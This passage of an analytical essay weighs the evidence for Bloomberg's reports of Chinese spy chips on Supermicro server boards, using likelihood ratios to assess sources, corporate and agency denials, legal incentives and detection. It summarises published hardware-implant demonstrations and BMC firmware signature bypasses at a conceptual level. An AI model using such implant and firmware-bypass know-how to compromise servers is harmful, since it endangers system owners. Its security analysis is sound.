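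The total stops near 2 because ten attendees can make it almost certain that the briefing happened, but cannot show that the briefers were right. Suppose the FBI had a 40% chance of giving such a briefing if the chips existed, and a 20% chance if they did not, perhaps because someone had misread an ordinary part. Suppose too that each person the reporters ask describes the briefing 90% of the time if it took place, and 5% of the time if it did not. For *n* people who all describe it:

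```
         0.4 x 0.9^n  +  0.6 x 0.05^n
ratio =  ----------------------------
         0.2 x 0.9^n  +  0.8 x 0.05^n

n = 1     1.77
n = 2     1.98
n = 10    2.00
```

The second witness helps a little, and the other eight add almost nothing.

The real sources fall somewhere between these extremes. Kumar's warning came from the FBI and Quinn's from the Air Force, while Janke relied on private examiners. If the three were independent, each with a ratio of 2, the combined ratio would be 8 and the odds about 1 to 6 (14%). But the Air Force may have learned of the chips from the FBI, in which case Quinn and Kumar count roughly as one source. Janke's examiners were working for the same FBI investigation, but they would have examined the part themselves, so his testimony is worth more than another executive's account of another meeting.

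Sources can end up repeating the reporters' own story. Mott's colleague told him about the chips in October 2018, the month Bloomberg published its first story, and Pixel Envy thought it quite plausible that the colleague was describing the article. If so, Mott's statement has a ratio of 1. But Mott called this colleague well placed and said that the FBI had alerted certain organisations, so the statement may rest on independent information.

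### The case for believing Bloomberg

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* quotes Bloomberg's defence of the 2018 story, which was that it followed more than a year of reporting and more than 100 interviews. The conversations with officials began under President Obama and continued under President Trump, so a leak campaign by one administration is a poor explanation. The reporters put their findings to the companies before publication and printed the denials in full. In 2021 they also printed facts that hurt their case, such as the agencies' continued purchases of Supermicro equipment.

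The named witnesses of 2021 made it much harder to believe that the reporters had built the story from an expert's hypotheticals and a few confused insiders. Kumar and Quinn say that government officials warned them in person about added chips on boards from this one manufacturer. Anyone who rejects the claim that the chips existed now has to explain why officials gave those warnings. A false alarm inside the government would explain them, but that would be a government error rather than a reporting error, and the reporters would still be right about the warnings.

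Bloomberg's account also had a little outside support. In October 2018, Norway's National Security Authority said it had known since June of "an issue" connected to Supermicro products, according to the Los Angeles Times, though it could not confirm Bloomberg's details. That issue could have been a firmware flaw rather than an implant.

Secrecy explains much of the missing evidence. Counterintelligence investigations are among the FBI's most closely held, and two former officials told Robertson and Riley that the government had classified the technical details of the chips. A source who hands over a classified test report risks prison, and publishing it may help investigators find him. The lack of a published document is therefore weaker evidence against the allegations than it would be in a story about accounting fraud, but it is still evidence. By Bloomberg's account, the contractor's report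 to Amazon came from a commercial firm and predated any contact with the authorities. It may have been confidential, but it was not obviously a state secret. Kumar and Mott both said they heard about the chips in unclassified settings.

Classified papers on the general threat did reach the public. In 2019, The Intercept reviewed intelligence documents from 2007 to 2013 that Edward Snowden had leaked. One was a 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, which represents the collective judgment of the US intelligence agencies. The agencies had high confidence that globalisation had increased the potential for secret subversion of technology supply chains, and moderate confidence that this would happen partly through tampering with manufacturing. They thought China was "probably" conducting supply chain operations already. They also admitted they lacked the access and technology to detect such operations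 reliably, so the shortage of known cases at the time was weak evidence that supply chains were safe.

A 2012 page from the agencies' internal wiki appears to refer to malicious BIOS code from the People's Liberation Army. It also lists BIOS versions from two major suppliers as "compromised", which may mean only that they had known flaws.

The Intercept pointed out that none of this material bears directly on Bloomberg's claims. The material supports the account of the 2010 Pentagon firmware episode more than the chip allegation, because the agencies seem to have seen Chinese BIOS implants but wrote about factory tampering mainly as something to expect. The papers are still a reason to consider the chip allegation more likely before weighing the evidence specific to it.

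### What the reporters could have published

The board model would have been the least risky detail to add. Supermicro had more than 600 designs, and in October 2018 security teams at banks and cloud companies were already examining their servers without knowing which design to suspect. Naming the model would have given every owner something to check, and would have exposed a source very little if the model was common. Robertson and Riley wrote that serial numbers trace boards to specific factories, yet they printed none. A serial number is riskier for a source, since fewer people would know it, but it would have tied the allegation to one production batch.

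The contractor's report to Amazon should have been published. Failing that, the contractor's name and the report's date would have let other journalists ask the firm whether it had written the report. Even a single X-ray image of the suspect board, beside one of a reference board, would have let engineers argue about a particular part instead of an artist's drawing.

The reporters could hardly have obtained a specimen from the FBI, but Amazon and Apple had supposedly found their own. One altered board with a sound chain of custody would have been stronger evidence than all the interviews.

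Short of that, they needed a named witness who had handled a board and could give its model, the position of the part and what the part did when he tested it. He might lose his job or face prosecution, but other experts could question him, and he would have much to lose by lying. If his testimony had a likelihood ratio of 20, it would raise the odds from 1:50 to 2:5 (a probability of 29%), whereas testimony from ten more executives who attended the same briefing would leave them at about 1:25.

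## Weighing the denials of companies and agencies

Most of Bloomberg's sources for its claims about the chips were anonymous, while many of the people who disputed those claims gave their names. According to Krebs on Security (2018), the companies' denials left them little room to backtrack later. But the statements differ greatly in what they commit the speaker to. A speaker who denies a fact says that the event did not happen. A speaker who denies knowledge says only that they have no evidence of it, which may be true even if it did happen, and one who declines to comment says neither.

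| Who and when | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, statement, 4 October 2018 | "Never found malicious chips"; no contact with the FBI about any | Fact |
| Apple, letter to Congress, October 2018 | The same, and no sign of the alleged outbound traffic | Fact |
| Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, October 2018 | "This did not happen" | Fact |
| Amazon, signed post, October 2018 | Never found modified hardware or malicious chips, "past or present" | Fact |
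| Supermicro, October 2018 | "No knowledge of any unauthorized components" | Knowledge |
| Supermicro, February 2021 | Never found malicious chips; nobody reported any to it | Fact about its own searches, otherwise knowledge |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 5 October 2018 | "No reason to doubt" Apple's and Amazon's assessments | Knowledge |
| US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 6 and 10 October 2018 | "No reason to doubt" the companies; no evidence for the article | Knowledge |
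| Rob Joyce, National Security Agency (NSA), 10 October 2018 | "Befuddled"; no leads | Knowledge |
| Christopher Wray, FBI director, 10 October 2018 | Would neither confirm nor deny an investigation | Refusal |
| Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence, 18 October 2018 | "Seen no evidence" | Knowledge |
| NSA, early 2021 | "Cannot confirm" the 2010 Pentagon incident; stands by its 2018 remarks | Knowledge at most |

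### What the companies committed themselves to

Apple and Amazon denied finding chips, which is narrower than denying that the chips existed. A company can truthfully say it found no chips even if its staff missed them. Similarly, Apple said only that it was not aware of an FBI investigation.

Apple gave details that other people could contradict. It said that Siri had never run on Supermicro servers, contrary to what The Information's sources had said. In a letter to Congress, which CRN's *Apple Sends Letter To Congress Denying China Hack* printed in full, Apple's vice president for information security, George Stathakopoulos, wrote that Apple's tools continuously scanned for the kind of outbound connections that Bloomberg described and had found nothing. He offered to brief congressional staff that week. Cook told BuzzFeed News, in remarks that Fox News' *Apple's Tim Cook demands Chinese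 spy chip story to be retracted* (2018) repeated, that he had been involved in Apple's response from the beginning and had spoken to the reporters himself, so he can't easily blame a badly briefed press office if the denial proves false.

Amazon's first denial, an emailed statement quoted in The Next Web's *Apple & Amazon refute Bloomberg report of tiny Chinese spy chips* (2018), was worded more loosely. Amazon said it was untrue that AWS knew of malicious chips "when acquiring Elemental", or that AWS had worked with the FBI on malicious hardware. This left open whether Amazon had found such chips after the purchase or had worked with another agency. emptywheel's *Rattled* asked about similar gaps, including which Amazon entity was speaking and whether the company had seen bad firmware.

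Amazon closed most of the gaps in its earlier denial with a blog post by Steve Schmidt, AWS's chief information security officer, titled *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. Schmidt extended the denial to any time and to "any Elemental or Amazon systems", and he denied that Amazon had taken part in an investigation with "the government", not just the FBI. He wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, which identified no modified chips or hardware. This contradicts Bloomberg's account of how Amazon learned of the chips. He did not mention malicious firmware, but Bloomberg's story about Amazon did not depend on it.

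Supermicro's denials are much weaker evidence because, by Bloomberg's own account, the company may not have known about any implants. Three former officials told Robertson and Riley that nobody informed Supermicro of the FBI's investigation. If they are right, Supermicro could have been sincere when it said in 2018 that it knew of no unauthorised parts, even if there were some. In 2021 Supermicro added that it had never found malicious chips, even after hiring an outside firm to look.

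### What the agencies said

Fortune (2021) reported that Tait thought the refutations too blunt and "too numerous" for Bloomberg's sourcing. Their number is weaker evidence than their bluntness, because some of the statements depend on others. According to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*, the NCSC said it had no reason to doubt the "detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple", and DHS echoed this the next day. Neither agency claimed to have examined a board, so if Apple and Amazon were wrong, the agencies could have been wrong too.

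DHS went slightly further on 10 October. CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’* reported that its secretary, Kirstjen Nielsen, told a Senate committee the department had no evidence supporting the article. But DHS may not have been in a position to know. People familiar with FBI counterintelligence inquiries said the department might not take part in them, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems* (2018). Coats was better placed, since he oversaw all the US intelligence agencies. He told CyberScoop he had seen no evidence of tampering, but added, "we're not taking anything for granted" (*Coats*, 2018).

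Joyce's statement is the best of the official statements. He was the NSA's senior adviser on cybersecurity strategy and had been the White House's top cybersecurity official. CyberScoop's *NSA official* reports that he had looked for support for the story, described his own access as "pretty great" and said that companies searching their networks had found nothing. *NSA Cyber Official Asks for First-Hand Accounts of Chip Hacking* (Voskuhl, 2018) records that he also appealed for anyone who could "hand us a board" to come forward. An official who knew of a secret investigation would take an odd risk by asking the public for evidence. Still, officials restrict some counterintelligence cases to a short list of named people, and Joyce may not have been on the list for this one.

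Supermicro later listed Wray among the officials who had "rebutted the story on the record", but he had not rebutted it. Wray told the senators that FBI policy was to neither confirm nor deny any investigation, and that they should not take his answer to imply that there was one. An agency that always gives this answer will give it whether or not an investigation exists, so the answer is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). He also said "Be careful what you read in this context", which sounds sceptical, but he didn't say which part of the article he meant.

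The FBI mattered most, because Bloomberg said it was running the investigation. *DHS and GCHQ join the China spy BS brigade*, published during the dispute, objected that the agency probably investigating, which it guessed was the CIA, had not issued a denial. The nearest thing to an FBI denial came secondhand from Bruce Sewell, Apple's recently retired general counsel, who told Reuters that he had telephoned his FBI counterpart, James Baker, in 2017. According to the passage reproduced in iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018), Baker called back a day later and said that nobody at the FBI knew what the story was about. Baker could not have disclosed a secret investigation to Apple's lawyer, but he could have declined to answer.

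Robertson and Riley print the NSA's full 2021 sentence, in which "cannot confirm" refers to the malicious BIOS code that the Pentagon allegedly found in 2010. Supermicro quoted the sentence as a response to "Bloomberg's new claims" in general, and the phrase often appears beside the agency's "befuddled" comment of 2018, as if the NSA had rejected the chips twice. An agency that may not reveal a classified incident cannot confirm it, so the sentence would be accurate even if the Pentagon account were entirely true. On the chips, the NSA said only that it stood by its 2018 comments. DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had both spoken against Bloomberg's 2018 story, declined to comment on the 2021 one, as did the FBI.

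### What the law punishes and what it permits

Joyce argued that the companies would suffer badly if they were found to have lied, according to MacRumors' *NSA Senior Advisor Latest to Question Report* (2018). Lying does carry legal risk, but the degree of risk varies.

Rule 10b-5 forbids companies that sell shares to the public in the United States from making false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The most useful precedent is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), in which a manufacturer had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was. The Supreme Court held that such denials could break the rule if the talks were material. It also noted that "no comment" generally counts as silence, which is not misleading unless the company has a duty to disclose. A company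 that wanted to hide a chip could therefore lawfully have declined to comment, but Apple and Amazon issued denials.

The legal risk of a false denial varies with the materiality of the subject to the company's investors. Sverdlik (2018) reported in *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg's Spy Chip Report* that Supermicro's share price fell 40% after the story, so a court could easily find that the subject was important to its investors. Amazon earned more than half of its 2018 operating profit from AWS, whose customers trust it with their data. Apple's few thousand Supermicro servers were a tiny part of its business, and its lawyers could argue that shareholders would not have cared. An investor who sued would also have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so a sincere mistake carries much less risk.

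Apple's letter to Congress carried more legal risk than a press release, though perhaps not as much more as it seems. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. But for statements to Congress, the law covers only administrative matters and investigations or reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or similar body. Apple appears to have volunteered the unsworn letter, so a prosecutor might have struggled to apply the statute. Prosecutors don't always act even in clearer cases. In March 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Within months, documents leaked by Snowden showed that it collected their phone records, but Clapper was never charged.

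A national security exemption in US securities law might let Apple disguise the cost of replacing compromised servers, but it would not protect a false press release. Under 15 U.S.C. 78m(b)(3), a company that cooperates with a federal agency on national security matters can escape liability for breaching its duties to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls, provided the head of the agency has issued a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive lapses after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send an annual summary to the intelligence committees of Congress. The exemption covers only those accounting duties, and Rule 10b-5, which prohibits misleading investors, comes from a different section of the law.

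Secrecy orders have a similar limit. A national security letter, which the FBI uses to demand customer records, can forbid a company to disclose that it received the demand. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can require a company to keep the surveillance secret. Both explain a company's silence, but neither requires it to make false statements. They also concern what the government has asked a company to hand over, whereas Apple and Amazon had supposedly found the chips in their own machines.

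A British case shows how a company behaves when it probably is under a gag order. In a letter to a UK tribunal, members of the U.S. Congress (2025) cited press reports that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to weaken the security of its iCloud backups. British law forbids a company that receives such an order from revealing it without permission. Apple did not deny the reports. It withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain and said it could no longer offer the feature there. In 2018, by contrast, Apple volunteered that it was "not under any kind of gag order or other confidentiality obligations". A gag order might have stopped Apple from admitting that the order existed, but it would not have forced Apple to deny it.

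The government could still have informally reduced Apple's legal risk from lying. If it had asked Apple to lie, federal prosecutors would be unlikely to charge the company, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a shareholder's lawsuit. This remains possible, but officials would have had to want Apple to tell a detailed lie to Congress and others, when a "no comment" would have kept the secret with far less risk.

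### How often would a firm deny a true story?

A firm accused of buying or selling compromised hardware has a commercial reason to deny it. In a companion post, emptywheel observed that concern for the companies' stock-market value, and for customers such as the US government agencies that AWS hosts, might drive some of the denials. Innocent firms have the same reason to deny an accusation, so a denial alone can't show whether the accusation is true.

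Suppose a company would deny an implant allegation in 60% of cases where it is true and 95% of cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio for a denial is then 0.60 / 0.95, or 0.63. A reader who started at odds of 1 to 10 that the allegation is true would move to about 1 to 16, a drop in probability from 9% to 6%. A routine denial should therefore change a reader's view only slightly.

The 60% figure covers firms that would deny the story for different reasons. Some would lie. Others would deny it sincerely because only a handful of employees knew and nobody had told the press office. According to Bloomberg, Apple kept the details "tightly held, even internally". Others would deny it because they had never investigated properly.

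By its own account, Apple looked for evidence of Bloomberg's claims mostly by means other than inspecting circuit boards. It said it checked servers for vulnerabilities and updated their firmware before using them, monitored their traffic and investigated the claims internally. A senior engineer told BuzzFeed News, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the internal investigation was "endoscopic", but added that Apple had received no chip or board to examine. Such a search would probably uncover a past incident that staff had recorded, but it could easily miss a chip that nobody had noticed.

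A false denial is also harder to maintain when more people know the truth. If Bloomberg's story is true, Cook, Sewell and Stathakopoulos at Apple and Schmidt at Amazon all either lied or didn't know about an event in their own areas of responsibility. If Apple replaced thousands of servers within weeks, technicians would have known too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 1% chance each year of going public by name. If 50 people know, the chance that all of them are still silent after eight years is 0.99^400, or about 2%. If only five know, it is 67%. Bloomberg counts three insiders at Apple and two at AWS among its sources, but none has come forward by name, even though the story has been public since 2018 and Apple has said that it is under no confidentiality obligation.

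### Crypto AG and PRISM

A false denial can last for decades. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged the machines so that they could read the messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992. After his release, he and other former employees aired their suspicions. The company denied everything, and its chief executive, Michael Grupe, disputed the charges on Swiss television. He knew they were true, according to an internal CIA history that the Washington Post and European broadcasters obtained in 2020. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the secret ownership later that year.

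Grupe was a named executive denying a fact, so those two features are not enough to make a denial trustworthy. But his situation was very different from Cook's. The CIA owned his company, which had no public shareholders to mislead, and the truth would have destroyed its business. Few employees knew the secret. Apple and Amazon would have been victims of the attack they denied, and victims sometimes disclose attacks themselves, as Google did in January 2010 when it announced that hackers in China had broken into its network. Crypto AG is a better comparison for an accused manufacturer whose managers are involved in the plot, which Bloomberg did not allege about Supermicro.

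The Crypto AG case also doesn't show how common false denials are. People remember it because the truth came out. Nobody has counted the false denials that were never exposed, or the honest ones that people forgot.

In June 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that an NSA programme called PRISM collected data directly from the servers of Apple, Google, Facebook and other companies. Apple said that it had never heard of PRISM and gave no government agency "direct access" to its servers. Google and Facebook also denied giving direct access. The government then acknowledged the programme and explained that officials sent a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company had to hand over the matching communications. In 2014, the NSA's general counsel said that the companies had known about the collection and that PRISM was an internal government name.

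On that account, the companies' denials of direct access were literally true. People still dispute whether the denials were honest, because many readers took them to mean that the companies were not regularly giving the NSA data under secret orders, when the companies were doing so. The companies' defenders reply that the companies were answering the newspapers' allegation of direct access.

A reader can test a denial by asking what is the worst thing that could have happened without making it false. Apple's PRISM denial was compatible with nearly the whole programme. Its 2017 statement that it was "not aware of" infected firmware did not rule out the infected driver. Its 2018 denial is much broader, covering malicious chips, "hardware manipulations" and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in any server, as well as any contact with any agency about such an incident. That denial could still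 be true if Apple's staff had missed a chip, or found an odd part and thought it harmless, but not if they had found what they took to be a Chinese spy chip and reported it to the FBI, as Bloomberg alleged.

### The value of a detailed, signed denial

The PRISM episode suggests that when Apple has something to hide, it chooses its words carefully and avoids outright lies. Gruber argued similarly in 2018 that, in his experience, Apple's press office spins but does not lie, and would say nothing rather than lie. He gave even more weight to Schmidt's signature on Amazon's denial, since Schmidt would presumably know more about such a breach than anyone else at the company. Weaver (2018) thought people were right to call the story a false alarm unless independent evidence appeared, partly because of the "incredibly strong denials."

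These denials should have a much lower ratio than 0.63. Many innocent firms would not issue such a detailed denial, but guilty firms would issue one far less often. Suppose a firm would publish a broad, specific denial signed by the responsible executive in 60% of cases where the allegation is false and only 5% where it is true. The ratio is then 1/12, and odds of 1 to 10 that the allegation is true fall to 1 to 120, a probability of about 0.8%.

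That ratio applies to the claim that Apple found the chips and knew what they were. The claim that altered boards existed somewhere needs another step, because Apple might never have noticed them. If altered boards existed, suppose there was a 70% chance that Apple knew about them and a 30% chance that it did not, in which case it would respond as an innocent firm would:

```
P(denial if boards existed)  =  0.7 x 5%  +  0.3 x 60%  =  21.5%
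P(denial if they did not)    =  60%
ratio                        =  21.5 / 60  =  0.36
```

Apple's denial nearly rules out Apple's discovery, but it only cuts the odds that the boards exist to about a third of what they were. If Amazon's denial is equally strong evidence and independent of Apple's, the two together cut those odds to about 1/8 of their original value. The denials would not be independent if officials had asked both companies to lie, so a combined figure nearer 1/4 is easier to defend.

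Amazon could easily have strengthened its denial further by publishing the outside security report on Elemental. Schmidt complained that Bloomberg had never seen the report, but he didn't release it. Even a copy with the unrelated findings blacked out might have shown whether the testers examined the boards.

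## Whether the implant could work and would have been noticed

Supermicro denied knowing of an implant. In a letter to customers, Supermicro (2018) also argued that a third party in the manufacturing process could hardly have made one work, because it would lack "pin-to-pin knowledge", meaning complete knowledge of the board's connections. The company treats its designs as trade secrets, gives each contractor only the part it needs, and says that none of its own employees has unrestricted access to a whole design. If the argument is right, Bloomberg's sources must be wrong about the chip.

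### Hudson's resistor

Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who had earlier built firmware attacks on Apple laptops, built an implant of this kind and described it in a conference talk, *Modchips of the State* (2018). On the Supermicro design he studied, data from the SPI flash reaches the BMC through a resistor, an ordinary two-ended component that covers little more than a square millimetre. Hudson's device replaces the resistor, which gives it part of only one of the six connections that a chip normally needs to work with this kind of memory. It therefore has to draw power from the data signal, derive the timing from the pattern of bits, and identify from the passing data which part of the flash the BMC is reading. It can change bits only from 1 to 0.

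That last limit rules out changing most of the firmware, because the BMC's main programs are a dense mixture of ones and zeros. But blank flash memory is all ones, and the area that holds the BMC's settings has blank space. The device turned some of those ones into zeros as they passed, so the BMC received a file that the flash did not contain. The file took the place of a network settings file, and the BMC ran the commands in it at startup. Hudson's commands only printed a message to show that they had run.

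Hudson's attack worked about once in 80 tries on real hardware and about half the time in a software emulation of the board. TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200* reports that his chip was slightly larger than the resistor and that he attached it with external wires. He therefore showed that the principle works on a real board but did not make a part that could pass for a resistor. He called the remaining work "a simple matter of engineering", which is his estimate, though others in the field share it. Wood (2018), who works on hardware security at the consultancy NCC Group, noted in *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* that capable processors already came in packages as small as 1.5 mm.

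With a success rate of one in 80, the implant would be nearly useless against a single chosen server. If each startup is an independent try and a failed try does no harm, the attacker needs about 55 restarts for an even chance of success, and a BMC rarely restarts because it runs for as long as the server has power. But if the BMCs in 7,000 such servers each restarted once, the code would run on about 88 of them.

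### The spare chip position and Elkins's firewall

Working from Bloomberg's pictures and downloaded firmware rather than an experiment, Markettos had already concluded that the attack "seems to pass the sniff test". His six-pin chip could do more than Hudson's because it would have proper power and all the signals. In the discussion at Light Blue Touchpaper, a hardware designer objected that a part in the pictured position would sit on insulating coating and make no electrical contact. He added that two chips driving one wire would interfere with each other. In reply, someone conceded that the attacker would have to change the board's layout files but argued that the implant could overpower the genuine chip's signal.

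Bloomberg's illustration placed the chip in an empty position between the flash and the BMC, exactly where Hudson would have put it. He took this as a sign that the article had received a proper technical review, but a simpler explanation is that competent people choose the same sort of spot. FitzPatrick named an empty chip position as a discreet place for an implant in advice he wrote in September 2017, after seeing a photograph of a server board, and later published on his site Securing Hardware. Their agreement with the picture therefore doesn't show that anyone had seen a chip there.

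A year after Bloomberg's story, Monta Elkins of the security company Foxguard showed how little money such an attack requires. Computing's *Tiny $2 spy chip can be added to IT hardware* reports that he used a $150 hot-air tool and a $40 microscope to solder a $2 hobbyist chip onto the main board of a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic. When the firewall started up, the chip attacked it through the serial port, a connection meant for administrators. According to a WIRED report quoted in Schneier's *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (2019), Elkins believed that most administrators would not notice the chip, though it would give a remote attacker deep control.

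Elkins attacked a different maker's product and added his chip by hand to a finished device, so his work is closer to interdiction than to seeding. It still bears on the Supermicro case because Hudson thought a similar administrative connection would be a much easier route into a BMC than editing data from the flash. Hudson had found such a connection on another manufacturer's board, but not on Supermicro's.

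This work refutes Supermicro's argument from secrecy. Hudson pointed out that the boards use standard flash chips and that the chip maker's public data sheet explains how they communicate, so an attacker needs to understand only one wire rather than the whole board. But Hudson largely agreed with Supermicro's other argument, that its inspections would have caught any added part. He thought it would be very difficult to attack a board during manufacture, especially if the attacker wanted to reach only a few customers.

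### What the factory should have noticed

Hudson had visited circuit board factories in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, though not Supermicro's, and described the checks an altered board would have to pass.

| Position of the part | Check that should catch it | What the attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| On the surface, with new copper tracks | A camera compares each bare layer with the design file | Altered design files at the factory |
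| Between the fibreglass layers | Probes test the electrical connections; X-rays show the part | Altered test equipment or test software, and a way to fit parts at a stage that normally involves none |
| In place of a resistor | X-rays show a chip where a plain component belongs | A board that nobody X-rays |

The camera compares the board with whatever file the factory supplies, so it is a weak safeguard if that file has been altered. In Bloomberg's account, middlemen persuaded plant managers to change the designs. Wood thought that hardly anyone without the original design could detect a change made before fabrication. Supermicro has the originals, and it wrote that one contractor's changes would not match the rest of the design. If both are right, the operation should have left a mismatch between Supermicro's files and the factory's, but an outsider could not check for it.

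Supermicro X-rayed boards only as spot checks, so the chance of catching an implant this way depends on how many boards were altered. Suppose it X-rayed one board in 1,000 at random (an invented rate). The chance that it X-rayed at least one altered board would be over 99% if 5,000 were altered, but about 5% if 50 were. An inspector would still have to notice the part, and the result would then be recorded in a company file. The absence of a publicly known failed test is therefore weak evidence against the allegation.

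### Traffic from chips that called home

Wood thought that unexplained network traffic was the easiest way to detect such an attack, and that companies like those Bloomberg named would catch it immediately. In the discussion of Markettos's post, an administrator of computing clusters objected that well-run sites keep their BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet, so a BMC could not contact an outside computer. Someone conceded in reply that this part of the story "isn't a perfect fit".

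An attacker could avoid both problems, with some trade-offs. The BMC could send data through the server's main network connection, but this would take more code than a simple change at startup. Hudson described how the BMC could instead plant code in the main processor's memory, letting data leave among the server's normal traffic. Wood added that an implant might stay silent until it received a particular signal. Researchers had demonstrated this in 2012 with a hard drive controller.

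All of this supports the case for a hypothetical implant more than the case for the alleged one, because the chips Bloomberg described sent network traffic. According to its 2018 report, American operatives used that traffic to count almost 30 victims, so each of those companies should have had traces in its logs. The absence of a public log is only weak evidence against the allegation, because companies rarely publish network logs and often delete old ones. Apple's statement that it looked for this traffic and found none is stronger evidence, but it adds nothing for a reader who has already counted Apple's denial.

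### The missing photograph

In November 2018 Schneier argued that if someone had put malicious chips onto boards "en masse", a photograph would already have appeared. A reader of Schneier on Security objected that a photograph of a part's exterior reveals little about what is inside. That is true, but a picture gives outsiders something to check. On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, the hardware hacker Hector Martin identified the part in its illustration as a mobile phone component that doesn't belong in a server.

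Boards with the implant should have turned up, as well as pictures. The cluster administrator said that large data centres normally use a server for three to five years, so most boards from 2014 and 2015 would have left service by about 2020, and some would have gone to second-hand dealers. Elemental had also sold servers to its own customers, over whom neither Amazon nor the FBI had much control. People looked for implants, including the security researcher Sophia D'Antoine, who took apart a Supermicro board on commission. She found a component on what should have been a test point, but an X-ray showed that it was a harmless inductor.

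Defenders of the story have three replies to the lack of a photograph or a board, and they are not equally good.

One reply is that the attackers needed only a few boards. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, argued that a factory can guess where a bulk order is going, and that one altered board can infect its neighbours in the data centre. FitzPatrick agreed that a factory can guess the destination. He thought Bloomberg had made the targeting sound harder than it was, because a factory assembles an order of 10,000 customised servers together. If only a few boards were altered, most of the expected traces would not exist, but this is a smaller claim than the one Bloomberg made in 2018. Weaver (2018), in *The China SuperMicro Hack*, read that report as describing bulk sabotage of thousands of servers. A handful of boards fits the "small batches" that two former officials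 described in 2021, but not the four factories and almost 30 victims in the 2018 report.

Investigators may also have seized the boards. Janke's account of two firms examining boards for the FBI gives this some support. But seizing the boards would not have removed the X-ray images that Amazon's security team supposedly made, and investigators could only have taken boards they knew about. By Bloomberg's own account, Apple denied the FBI access to its hardware and Amazon left the Beijing chips in place.

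The last reply is that the evidence is classified, as two former officials told Robertson and Riley. Secrecy rules deter officials and contractors with security clearances from speaking, but they don't stop a dealer in Rotterdam from reporting an odd part on a used board.

Invented numbers can show how much each reply helps. Suppose there were 5,000 altered boards, owners resold one in ten, and three in 1,000 of the new owners examined theirs closely enough to find the part and published it. That gives 1.5 expected finds. Suppose leaks from companies would have added an expected 1.0 public traces by now, and leaks from government 0.5, for a total of 3.0. If the traces are independent, the chance of seeing none is *e* to the power of minus the total. The table assumes that seizure removes half of the finds on used boards, and that classification stops half of the company leaks and four-fifths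 of the government ones.

| Assumption | Used boards | Company leaks | Government leaks | Total | Chance of no public trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 boards | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 5,000, with seizures | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 11% |
| 5,000, evidence classified | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 12% |
| 5,000, seized and classified | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 50 boards | 0.015 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 54% |
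| 50, seized and classified | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 78% |

If a false story would also leave no trace, the last column is the likelihood ratio for the silence since 2018. Even with both seizure and secrecy, the ratio for a large scheme is only about 1/4, meaning the silence is about a quarter as likely if the scheme was real as if the story was false. Assuming fewer boards raises the ratio more than assuming both seizure and secrecy. The missing photograph is therefore good evidence against the operation described in 2018 but poor evidence against a small one.

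### Why not just change the firmware?

Schneier's other objection was that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. FitzPatrick, who had made this case in more detail, thought altered BMC firmware could provide most of what Bloomberg described, just as stealthily and at far lower cost. Altered firmware also leaves no physical object to find. He compared the implant to a specially made screw that opens a secret compartment in a suitcase, when everybody has a key to the suitcase's ordinary lock.

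FitzPatrick also thought that hardware attacks scale badly. Putting malicious software on 10,000 machines is a matter of systems management, he wrote, while putting malicious hardware on them "starts out as an HR problem", since people have to handle every board. The attacker also receives traffic from every board, though he may want only one customer's. If ten million boards contacted the same server, everyone would notice, and FitzPatrick admitted that he had no solution to that problem.

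Later research on Supermicro's BMCs supports him on cost. Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, took control of the BMC on a widely used Supermicro board through software alone. They needed full control of the server's operating system but no physical access and no BMC password. They could then raise the main processor's voltage until it was permanently destroyed. They also credit the security company Eclypsium with showing in 2018 that an attacker could alter BMC firmware on several generations of Supermicro boards without an implant. (They call Bloomberg's article "widely disproven", which overstates the case, since nobody has examined the boards in question.)

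Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that its next generation of boards had secure BMC updates. In September 2025 the security company Binarly published two flaws that bypass such protection, catalogued as CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198. Ivanov (2025) explains in *Broken Trust* that the BMC checked a digital signature over the parts of an update that the update file itself listed as signed. An attacker could change the list so that the signature still matched while the BMC installed malicious code. The second flaw also defeated the Root of Trust, a hardware-backed feature meant to guarantee that the firmware is genuine.

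The first of these flaws bypassed a fix that Supermicro had issued in January 2025. Binarly then bypassed the next round of fixes too. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) concluded that the January 2026 patches fixed the vulnerability, after more than a year and three attempts.

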